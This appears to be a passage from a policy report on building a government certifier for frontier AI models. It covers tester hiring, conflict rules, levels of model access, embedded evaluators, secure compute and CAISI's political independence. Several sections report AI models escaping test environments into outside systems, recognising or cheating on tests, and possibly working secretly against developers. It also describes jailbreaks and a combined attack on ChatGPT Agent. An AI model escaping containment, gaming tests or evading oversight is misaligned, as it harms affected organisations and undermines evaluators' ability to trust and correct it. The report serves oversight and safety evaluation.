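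Security clearance further limits the choice of staff. Some posts at UK AISI require only basic checks, but the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who arrives from California can start attacking safeguards, but may have to wait two years before seeing secret intelligence about how criminals or foreign governments use AI. Someone on a two-year appointment would qualify only as it ended. A certifier would therefore need some long-term residents on each team that handles classified evidence.

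Hiring is slow even when a post doesn't require a high security clearance. US agencies have recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a post, against an official target of 80. UK AISI gives technical applicants one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. These steps would be hard to skip, because a weak tester might miss a danger without anyone noticing. But a good candidate may accept a company's offer in the meantime.

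Matching the companies' offers to new PhDs would cost an extra $195,200 for each of the 44 testers in the earlier estimate. That comes to about $8.6 million a year, which a certifier with $100 million could afford. The main obstacles are legal and political. Congress would have to accept that a tester straight out of university earns nearly as much as the president's $400,000. Even that salary would not match what the companies offer the most experienced people. Many of UK AISI's staff gave up pay packages worth millions.

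### Ways around the pay scale

Britain has partly exempted UK AISI from civil service pay limits by letting it add a technical allowance to salaries. At the highest advertised level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, which nearly doubles the pay. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of the base salary and does not cover the allowance.

CAISI can pay more than the General Schedule cap by using NIST's senior scientific posts or appointing people outside the competitive civil service. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI would have to do this for senior researchers and team leaders. But pay in the senior scientific posts is also capped, at about $225,000 in 2025, which is less than 60 per cent of what a new PhD can earn at an AI company.

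The Federation of American Scientists proposes a national AI laboratory that would not be bound by federal pay rules. A university, company or non-profit would run it under a long-term contract with the Commerce Department, much as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The staff would not be civil servants, so the laboratory could recruit from the same pool as industry. The Federation also expects the freedom to publish to attract people, since many leading researchers have looked for university posts despite much lower salaries. The smallest version would employ dozens of researchers and support staff.

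Recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to establish. The department must also have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the laboratory's work. For certification, the laboratory could run the tests, but the certifier would still need staff who can tell whether the laboratory's conclusions follow from the results.

Borrowing staff is quicker than hiring. Another agency can lend an employee and keep paying the salary, and a federal exchange scheme lets CAISI take people from universities, non-profits and state governments. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also lists guest researcher arrangements. The Institute for Progress regards temporary loans from other agencies and institutions as a stopgap that would supply too few people even for the limited version of CAISI it describes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers lend engineers to build shared testing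 equipment. That is reasonable as long as those engineers do not set the pass marks or test their employer's model.

At his hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios told Congress that he wanted an organisation able to recruit talented people "for tours of duty", as FedScoop reported. Some already describe working at UK AISI in those terms. A tour lets someone serve the public for a couple of years without giving up a career in industry, but it leaves the certifier recruiting constantly. Suppose that each post stands empty for three months between occupants and that a new tester needs another three months to become useful. To keep 44 testers productive, a certifier would then need these numbers:

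| Length of stay | Posts | New testers to hire each year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 57 | 25 |
| Five years | 49 | 9 |

Short-term appointments suit researchers who bring the latest techniques from industry better than they suit inspectors, who become more valuable as they get to know a company. A certifier could reserve perhaps a third of its posts for short-term appointments and offer careers in the rest.

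Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers of that kind, with scholarships to supply the recruits. The government would pay for a student's degree in return for several years of work. US intelligence agencies use such schemes to compete with private employers. Scholarships take years to produce staff, however. A doctoral student who won one in 2027 might start work in 2032, as a junior tester. Scholarships also need guaranteed posts at the end, or graduates will owe service to an agency that isn't hiring. In late November 2026, UK AISI listed no open technical roles. A flat budget or the reorganisation of its department might explain that, but a shortage of applicants was evidently not the only limit on its hiring at the time.

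### Staff who come from developers and go back

Both institutes depend on former employees of the companies they test. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at CAISI, previously led OpenAI's work on model alignment, which aims to make models do what people intend. Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she joined UK AISI. People with that experience know where a company would keep the records of a skipped test, but they may trust former colleagues too readily.

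Staff can also be biased against developers. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because he thought the stakes were so high, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. A developer that received a bad verdict from a former employee who had left in alarm might reasonably ask for a second opinion.

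| Rule | What it is meant to prevent | Cost in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal from a former employer's cases | Judging old colleagues too kindly or too harshly | Small in a large team; in a small one, the only specialist may have to step aside |
| Ban on owning developers' shares | Profiting from a favourable verdict | High for early employees, whose shares may be hard to sell |
| Cooling-off period after leaving | Going easy on a future employer | Grows with the length of the ban; highest for people on short tours |

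US ethics rules generally keep new officials out of cases involving a former employer for one year. With six developers of similar size, someone from one of them could still review models from the other five. But if two of a certifier's four biologists came from Anthropic, half the team could not review Anthropic's models during their first year. The certifier could borrow a biologist from another agency for those reviews.

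A shareholding ban is easier to enforce than a recusal, because the certifier can check compliance before the person starts. But it can cost a recruit a great deal of money. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion, 225 times as much, although later share issues would have diluted his holding. He told the New York Times that with a mortgage it "wasn't a trivial decision at all". Employees of private companies often can't sell their shares when they want to, so an absolute ban could keep them from starting for months. A certifier could let them work on other developers' models until they can sell.

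Neither rule covers a tester who hopes to get a job at a developer next year. One model is American bank supervision, where a senior examiner who has led the supervision of a bank may not take paid work there for a year after leaving government. A similar ban in AI would cost recruits more. A new PhD who spends two years at the top federal rate gives up about $390,000 compared with company pay. If they then had to wait a year before joining any developer, and worked elsewhere at the government rate, they would give up another $195,000, or half as much again.

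The certifier could pay departing testers during their cooling-off period. With 25 leaving each year, that would cost about $4.9 million at the top federal pay rate. It would be cheaper to apply the cooling-off period only to decision-makers and to inspectors assigned to one company, who have the most influence over a verdict. Junior testers can do less harm, especially if a second person repeats their most important tests. All staff should give up their shares in the companies the certifier assesses, because it could hardly explain to the public why its testers profit from companies they pass.

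Nguyen and colleagues want conflict rules that make evaluation "a profession rather than a waystation to frontier company employment". Rules alone will not achieve that while the companies pay so much more. A long ban on moving to those companies, without better pay or secure careers, would mostly reduce the number of applicants to the certifier. Refusing to hire anyone from a particular developer would be worse still. CAISI lost its new director in April over his past at Anthropic.

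### What a small team can do

Some argue that government needs only a few very good people. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood argue in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted many of the trends that surprised Washington, such as AI's rising demand for energy.

By spring 2026, UK AISI's hundred or so technical staff had tested more than 30 advanced models and found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of every leading one. They published results on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it. They also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. CAISI's few dozen staff include some of the strongest technical people in Washington, but it has no known results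 that match these, which suggests that a few dozen people may be too few even for testing.

Certifying a model takes more work than finding a flaw, however, because a red team can stop once it has broken the safeguards, while a certifier has to judge how hard they are to break and whether the testers looked in the right places. The work also grows as safeguards improve. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced in December 2025 that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Another 40-fold increase would turn a six-hour attack into 240 hours of work, or six working weeks for one person. The four-week test in the earlier staffing example would then be too short, so the certifier would have to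 add testers or accept less certainty.

UK AISI's staff also help other countries and, as 10 Downing Street announced, must publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The institute does not receive information about how the leading models are trained and created, so it has had little chance to develop its ability to carry out the inspections that certification requires. Its record is good evidence that a hundred specialists can test the leading models, but they could not also inspect every developer, monitor every certificate and write the standards.

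### Automated evaluation

AI can take over some of the testers' work. The algorithm that broke the chatbot's safeguards sent far more prompts than four people could have typed. In July 2026, AISI said its engineers had used frontier models to search their own research platform for security mistakes. A certifier could use similar tools to run standard tests overnight, sort the results and flag transcripts for a person to read.

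People still have to decide what the tests mean. UK AISI reported in the summer of 2026 that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing power changes its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Software can run the test at any limit, but a person has to choose the limit that matches what a real attacker could afford. The best automated graders are also frontier models, so a certifier using them would rely on one applicant's product to judge a competitor's model or a model from the same company.

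A certifier should expect to keep most of its test builders, since tests need replacing as models improve. Models' success rate on UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, and a test that every new model passes can no longer distinguish between them. These results make the Institute for Progress look optimistic in expecting evaluations to run for many years before they need major updates, which would let CAISI move test builders to other work.

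If automation cut the work in each assessment by a quarter, the certifier would need 33 testers instead of 44, which would help when recruits are so hard to find. But developers use the same technology to speed up their own research. If it allowed them to release a third more models a year, the certifier would need 44 testers again.

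## Access to models, computing power and secure facilities

Testers who have only the public version of a model can learn how well its safeguards hold, but not what it could do for someone who got past them. Developers decide how much more access to give, and that decision limits what a certifying body could honestly certify.

### Five levels of access

| What the assessor gets | What the assessor can conclude | What stays hidden |
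|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How well the released safeguards resist attack | What the model could do if it did not refuse |
| A version with safeguards off | What the model can do for an attacker | Why it behaved as it did |
| Records of its reasoning | Whether it cheated, or noticed that it was being tested | Dangers in models that customers have not seen |
| Internal models before release | Whether danger arises during training or internal use | How the model works inside, and what retraining would bring out |
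| The weights | How easily someone could retrain the safeguards away | How the developer trained the model and uses it |

If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, testers can put the same question to a version without safeguards to find out whether the model is able to answer. A good score can still mislead them, because a model that copied the answer from a hidden file may produce the same output as one that worked it out. Records of the model's step-by-step reasoning can show which happened.

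METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final version, a version without safeguards and the raw reasoning. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text that METR published. Earlier in the year, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Those companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over its report.

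A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. An assessor with the weights can retrain the model or look inside it for signs of deception that never appear in its written reasoning. The developer could instead run the same experiments on its own machines at the assessor's request. This avoids making a second copy of the weights, but the assessor then has to trust the developer to run the experiments faithfully.

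Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo would gain from such access, but its argument is hard to dismiss when models recognise tests, because good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

Even with the weights, an examiner cannot tell whether engineers skipped a safety test, so inspections also need access to the developer's records and staff. METR suggested in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

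### What the government institutes get

CAISI and UK AISI both test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. In July 2025, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits CAISI with finding two new vulnerabilities. CAISI's testers first thought neither could be exploited, then combined them with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

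UK AISI received prototypes, internal policy documents and versions of models with some protections removed. It could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. The two sides met every week, and the institute filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

This is OpenAI's own account of its cooperation in 2025. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly keeping new models from UK AISI. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. On those terms, a certifier could not promise to examine the next version of a model it had already certified.

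The EU AI Office has the legal power to demand access. The EU's code of practice also requires its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In autumn 2026, developers and evaluators disagreed about how much access is adequate.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices and systems, often for months. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. By late November, Anthropic had come much closer than OpenAI to keeping this promise.

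Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. These redactions can still be extensive, as they were in METR's study of AI research at Anthropic.

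Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still redact their reports.

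On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run; a wider study of monitoring still needs agreement |
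| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | May not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced the longest fixed term, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

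Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December for its embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI. It states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

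Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, so a certifier would learn little about compliance from the pilots. The pilots may well uncover dangerous behaviour, though, and no law required OpenAI to allow them.

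Both companies worried that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A national certifier could not accept the second measure, because it has to examine every developer. It could assign a separate team to each company and restrict what the teams tell one another, but it would need more staff.

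### Computing power for long tests

Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A chatbot usually answers a question in seconds or minutes, but an agent may work for hours with tools and simulated networks that the tester has to supply.

Suppose a certifier has 100 agent tasks, tries each with four different set-ups, and runs every combination five times because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. If each of these 2,000 runs lasts eight hours, the test takes 16,000 agent-hours. The certifier would need about 133 agents working around the clock to finish in five days, or about 222 to finish in three. The rate-limited connections that outside researchers often share could not support this. If the certifier doubled the length of each run to see what a more patient attacker could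 achieve, it would need twice as many agents to finish in the same time.

The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year in total, including computing and contractors. It budgets computing at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million. That would rent about 220 graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip that runs these models, for a full year if each costs $3 an hour.

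Developers often supply the computing power. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. OpenAI will pay for the computing in Transluce's pilot. These arrangements save the evaluators money, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to see the test questions. Government testers could not send it classified questions about nuclear weapons, for example, so they need the model on their own machines for those tests.

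### The plan for CAISI+

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by one of its policy fellows, proposes an enlarged CAISI, called CAISI+, with such machines. CAISI+ would stay in the Commerce Department and have separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

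CAISI+ would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff, using special hiring powers and higher pay. Between 40 and 60 per cent of all staff would do research, and another 25 to 35 per cent would do security work, such as attacking models and assessing whether they could help to make weapons. The rest would work on policy, law, purchasing and administration.

Some tests require access to a model's weights, so CAISI+ would have to host the models itself. The memo proposes a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to Security Level 5. This is the highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND and is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Less sensitive tests would run at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

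The secure cluster could be fairly small. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 GPUs, while Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000. If one copy of a frontier model occupied 16 GPUs, a cluster of 512 could hold 32 copies, each serving about four of the 133 agents in the example above. That seems manageable. A cluster of 128 could hold only eight copies, each serving about 17 agents, and the tests might take longer.

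Security is the harder problem. Gladstone AI, a consultancy cited in the memo, believes that no existing data centre or AI company is secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing a model. The builders of the facility would therefore have to do new research first. According to the memo, the risk of theft would be unacceptable if CAISI+ held model weights without a secure cluster.

By law, the director of CAISI+ would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to call emergency meetings of national security officials and put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing. This would get urgent findings to the president quickly but also draw CAISI+ closer to the intelligence agencies. The memo leaves most legal powers for later. The White House would study whether CAISI+ needs subpoena power, mandatory incident reports or a right of access to models,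 then report to Congress.

The proposal is for a five-year authorisation, with a review by Congress's auditors after three years. Under its timetable, construction would start 12 to 18 months into the project, and CAISI+ would reach full capacity by early 2027. That date is no longer realistic, because CAISI's whole budget for fiscal 2026 was less than a tenth of the lowest set-up estimate. The $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act draft would total $300 million over three years, which is still less than the $356 million total of the memo's lowest estimates for set-up and three years of operation.

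Using existing facilities would be cheaper than building new ones. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants as assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure facilities and technical staff. But a building that is secure enough for classified documents may not be secure enough for the weights of a frontier model. Until a suitable building is available, government testers could do the most sensitive work at the developer's site, where they would not need a second copy of the model.

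### Espionage and classified findings

A spy who breaks into a certifier, rather than a single developer, might reach every developer's unreleased models, along with notes on how to defeat their safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues expect such a body to become one of the world's highest-value espionage targets. The certifier could make itself less attractive to spies by holding model weights only for tests that require them and deleting them afterwards. It could also keep each developer's material on a separate network.

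The findings may be dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if the body handles secrets badly, it could turn into an arm of the intelligence agencies without the protections that normally apply to those agencies. If it avoids security matters altogether, the United States might learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary. They propose three tiers of disclosure and want the body to define them before it has any classified findings. The examples below, from an imaginary biology test, show how the tiers could work.

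| Tier | Who sees it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified rating | Everyone | The model exceeds the limit for biological risk |
| Confidential finding | The developer | The kinds of request that got past its safeguards |
| Classified detail | Officials with security clearance | The steps in making a weapon that the model made easier |

The developer needs enough detail to repair the model, but many of its engineers will have no security clearance. The certifier should therefore write the confidential findings so that engineers can act on them without the classified details. Nguyen and colleagues also propose that a small group of cleared intelligence staff pass information about threats to the people who design the tests, without the government writing the tests itself.

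They warn that national security designations expand when nobody defines their limits. Officials may lose their jobs for releasing a harmful detail but rarely face consequences for withholding a harmless one. A developer may also prefer that a bad result be classified rather than made public. The United States already has this problem with its secret cyber benchmark and unpublished testing framework, and the halt to CAISI's public reports left outsiders with even less information.

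Congress could limit the spread of secrecy by listing the kinds of detail that officials may classify and making each classification expire on a set date unless officials renew it. The certifier should publish every verdict and disclose when classified evidence affected it. Otherwise a company could lose a certificate without its customers learning that the reason was secret.

### Harm caused by tests

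A secure facility has to protect against spies and contain the models under test. In 2026, models reached real outside systems during tests by developers, contractors and UK AISI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes incidents at both companies in which models got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI (2026) says that two outside firms that tested its models also reported activity beyond the intended limits. It attributed this to how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with its models' growing abilities.

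Capability tests are especially risky because testers often lower the safeguards. Testers also want the test environment to look realistic, but an agent can do more damage when it can reach more real services. For dangerous tests, a certifier should give the agent simulated services and no route to the internet, even if that makes the results somewhat less realistic. A separate team should check the isolation before each test and assume the model will try to escape.

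Isolation can fail, so someone also has to watch the agents and have the authority to stop them. People cannot read everything that 133 agents do at once. Mother Jones reported that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators acknowledged that those agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. A certifier should therefore use software that automatically stops a test when an agent contacts an outside system, and people should decide whether to restart it. The certifier should keep the logs where the agents being tested cannot alter them.

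If an agent escapes the test environment, the certifier should warn the affected organisation immediately, then the developer and any other body testing the same model. The CAISI+ memo raises the possibility of an incident-reporting system with subpoena powers, like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. An independent investigator of that kind would be particularly useful when the certifier caused the incident, because the certifier should not investigate itself.

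Deciding who pays for the damage is harder. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If a certification test caused damage, a developer that supplied a model without safeguards, a contractor that set up the test network badly and a certifier that approved the arrangement could all blame one another.

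A victim could have particular trouble suing a US government tester. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for negligence by federal employees, but it excludes claims over many decisions that involve policy judgment and does not cover independent contractors. Before each test, contracts should therefore settle who is responsible for what, and contractors should carry insurance. Congress could also require the testing body to compensate victims first and then recover the money from the contractor or developer at fault.

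## Independence and answerability

A certifier with good testers and full access to a model can still issue a worthless certificate if someone outside it can rewrite the test report or order it to pass the model. Governments usually promise to prevent this by making the certifier "independent". That term covers two separate protections, and a certifier with both must still be answerable to someone.

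Suppose testers find that a model gives usable help with a biological weapon in 12 of 100 attempts. Independence of technical findings means that no minister, company or senior manager can change that figure or keep it out of the file. The certifier's decision-makers then compare the result with the standard. If the limit is 5 in 100, independence of the certification decision means that they should refuse the certificate even if the president's office calls to stress the company's importance. Elected politicians may properly set the limit itself, provided they do so in advance and for every developer.

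Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into information, debate and judgment. A certifier is accountable in this sense if outsiders can see what it did, a competent forum such as a legislature or court can make it explain itself, and that forum can impose consequences. If nobody interferes with an agency's scores but no outsider ever sees them, its findings are independent but it is not answerable for them. The public evidence suggests that CAISI was close to that position by the end of 2026.

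### CAISI in 2026

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. The removal is well documented, but the account of the motive comes from press reports. According to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, the Washington Post reported that the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked. Two months earlier the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites*. Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

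In June, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the president's new executive order. This account comes from unnamed people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. They also said the White House had made CAISI take down an announcement of testing work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI continued to test models internally.

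The halt had exceptions. On 17 July CAISI released NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and six days later it released an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, done with UK AISI, which NIST (2026) updated in August. Both are Chinese models that anyone can download. The GLM-5.2 report does include scores for American models. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 41 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57. The report also puts GLM-5.2 about level with the best American models in mathematics, a result that someone editing to favour American models might have left out. That is weak evidence of independence, but nothing public suggests that anyone has altered a CAISI score.

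Selective publication is harder to rule out. If a government publishes full assessments only of foreign rivals, readers will get a lopsided picture even if every figure is right. Politicians can also add their own interpretation. When CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, the NIST announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". UK AISI, by contrast, had published only on American systems until 2026, according to an article in Just Security by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department.

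Fall resigned in July after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration did not explain why. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. That month the White House had left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies.

Two further reports about who directs CAISI rely on anonymous officials. In October Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If so, the White House gained a share in running CAISI at about the time Burns lost his job, with the consent of the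 Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

In November two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). The Associated Press did not name the office or say whether the October plan had gone ahead. It also said the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad for the summer, but it raises a question about the autumn, because officials had finished the testing framework required by the executive order in August, which removed the most obvious reason for a pause.

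The flow of information has not improved since then. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office refused to release key documents on the framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy Project. In early December the government met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The plan is for an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and judge whether the companies are keeping their promises, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The committee will supervise voluntary commitments, but it will not make CAISI's own results more visible.

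### Closeness to the president

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's work, and that officials could change or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

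Others expect CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps money. They have a point, because its formal place in the Commerce Department gave it little influence over the decisions on Fable and GPT-5.6. A White House official told The Information that the reason to bring the centre's leaders closer was poor coordination with Commerce. Kratsios would also be a useful supporter, because he told Congress in July that the centre could use more resources.

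Most of the hoped-for benefits have not yet appeared. Congress sets CAISI's budget, and its allocation was still $10 million in November. The other backer would be Cairncross, who reportedly helped to silence the centre in June. Under him, CAISI could easily gain influence inside the government while the public learns less.

The critics may also be wrong about who applied the pressure. According to the Wall Street Journal, the pressure to stop publishing came from security officials who wanted more control over model evaluation. OpenAI was lobbying to preserve CAISI. David Sacks, the investor who advises the White House on AI, did warn that overzealous testing could slow deployment, but his warning applied to any tester. Rules that guarded only against industry influence would not have covered what reportedly happened in June.

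### The British institute

UK AISI is at least as close to its head of government. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. The interim director at the time, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The institute is part of a ministry whose job includes attracting AI companies to Britain.

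It has nevertheless kept publishing, including findings that embarrass those companies. Its connections seem to have made other departments listen without stopping it from speaking publicly. This is the best evidence that closeness to those in power need not silence a testing body. But it also reflects the restraint of particular ministers, and no law obliges their successors to show the same restraint.

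When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute in February 2025, he also narrowed its focus to threats such as weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child abuse, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. Focusing a small institute on the gravest dangers may have been reasonable, but Parliament did not vote on the change, because no statute had set the original mandate. If the institute had been issuing certificates that covered discrimination, ministers could have ended that part of the scheme simply by announcing it.

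Neither government needed new legislation for any of the changes below.

| Change | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| New name | June 2025 and autumn 2026 | February 2025 |
| New tasks | June 2025 | February 2025 |
| New leaders | April and July 2026 | An interim director in September 2025; two new directors by November 2026 |
| Fewer public reports | June 2026, with exceptions (unnamed sources) | No comparable halt reported |
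| New place in government | Three officials to the White House, planned in October 2026 (unnamed sources) | Government decision in 2026 to disband the parent ministry |

CAISI's revised tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards, MeriTalk reported. These duties would be awkward for a certifier, because a Chinese or European developer could reasonably doubt that CAISI would judge its model as it judges an American one. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, State or War because Commerce exists to promote growth, according to Transformer. The new parent department would have different interests, but it could interfere just as easily.

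### Seven safeguards

A fixed term, such as five years, gives the head of a certifier a departure date that does not depend on elections. It would not have prevented Burns's dismissal, because a government can dismiss someone halfway through a term, and it could not have kept Fall, who left by choice. If the same law had also set a deadline for filling the vacancy, NIST's director could not have run the centre as a second job for months.

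Burns needed a rule that allows dismissal only for cause, which in American law usually means inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Having once worked for Anthropic is none of these. The Supreme Court limits Congress's power to pass such a rule, though Britain's Parliament faces no similar limit. In 2020 the Court struck down this protection for the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency with wide executive powers, but left room for it in subordinate posts with limited duties. Congress would therefore have a better chance of protecting a chief tester than a director who can keep products off the market, which is a practical reason to give the two jobs to different people.

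A duty to publish would have done most to prevent the damage in June. The law could require a report within 30 days of each completed evaluation and let officials withhold only listed kinds of detail, such as working attack methods. The duty would have to cover every model tested, or a government could still choose which results to release. It would also have addressed an older failure. According to the article in Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stalled inside the government. Developers may share less with a tester that must publish, so the duty works best where the tester also has a legal right of access.

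Giving reasons matters most when a certifier refuses or withdraws a certificate, because the developer needs to know what to fix and everyone else needs to know whether the certifier would treat a rival the same way. The same rule could cover officials' instructions to the certifier. An official who wanted to stop its reports would have to put the order and the reasons in writing, and the certifier would publish both. CAISI issues no certificates, but such a rule could apply to it too. Cairncross might still have ordered it to halt its reports, but newspapers would not have had to piece together what happened from anonymous sources.

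An appeal process would have changed little in CAISI's case, since the centre made no decision that a developer could contest. A certifier needs an appeal process, and its design affects how strict the certifier will be. If only developers can appeal, a tribunal can overturn wrongful refusals but will never review wrongful passes, so managers who dislike losing cases will learn to pass doubtful models. Other regulators and organisations that represent the people at risk should therefore be able to appeal too. A technical panel could rerun disputed tests, and a court could check whether the certifier had followed its own rules.

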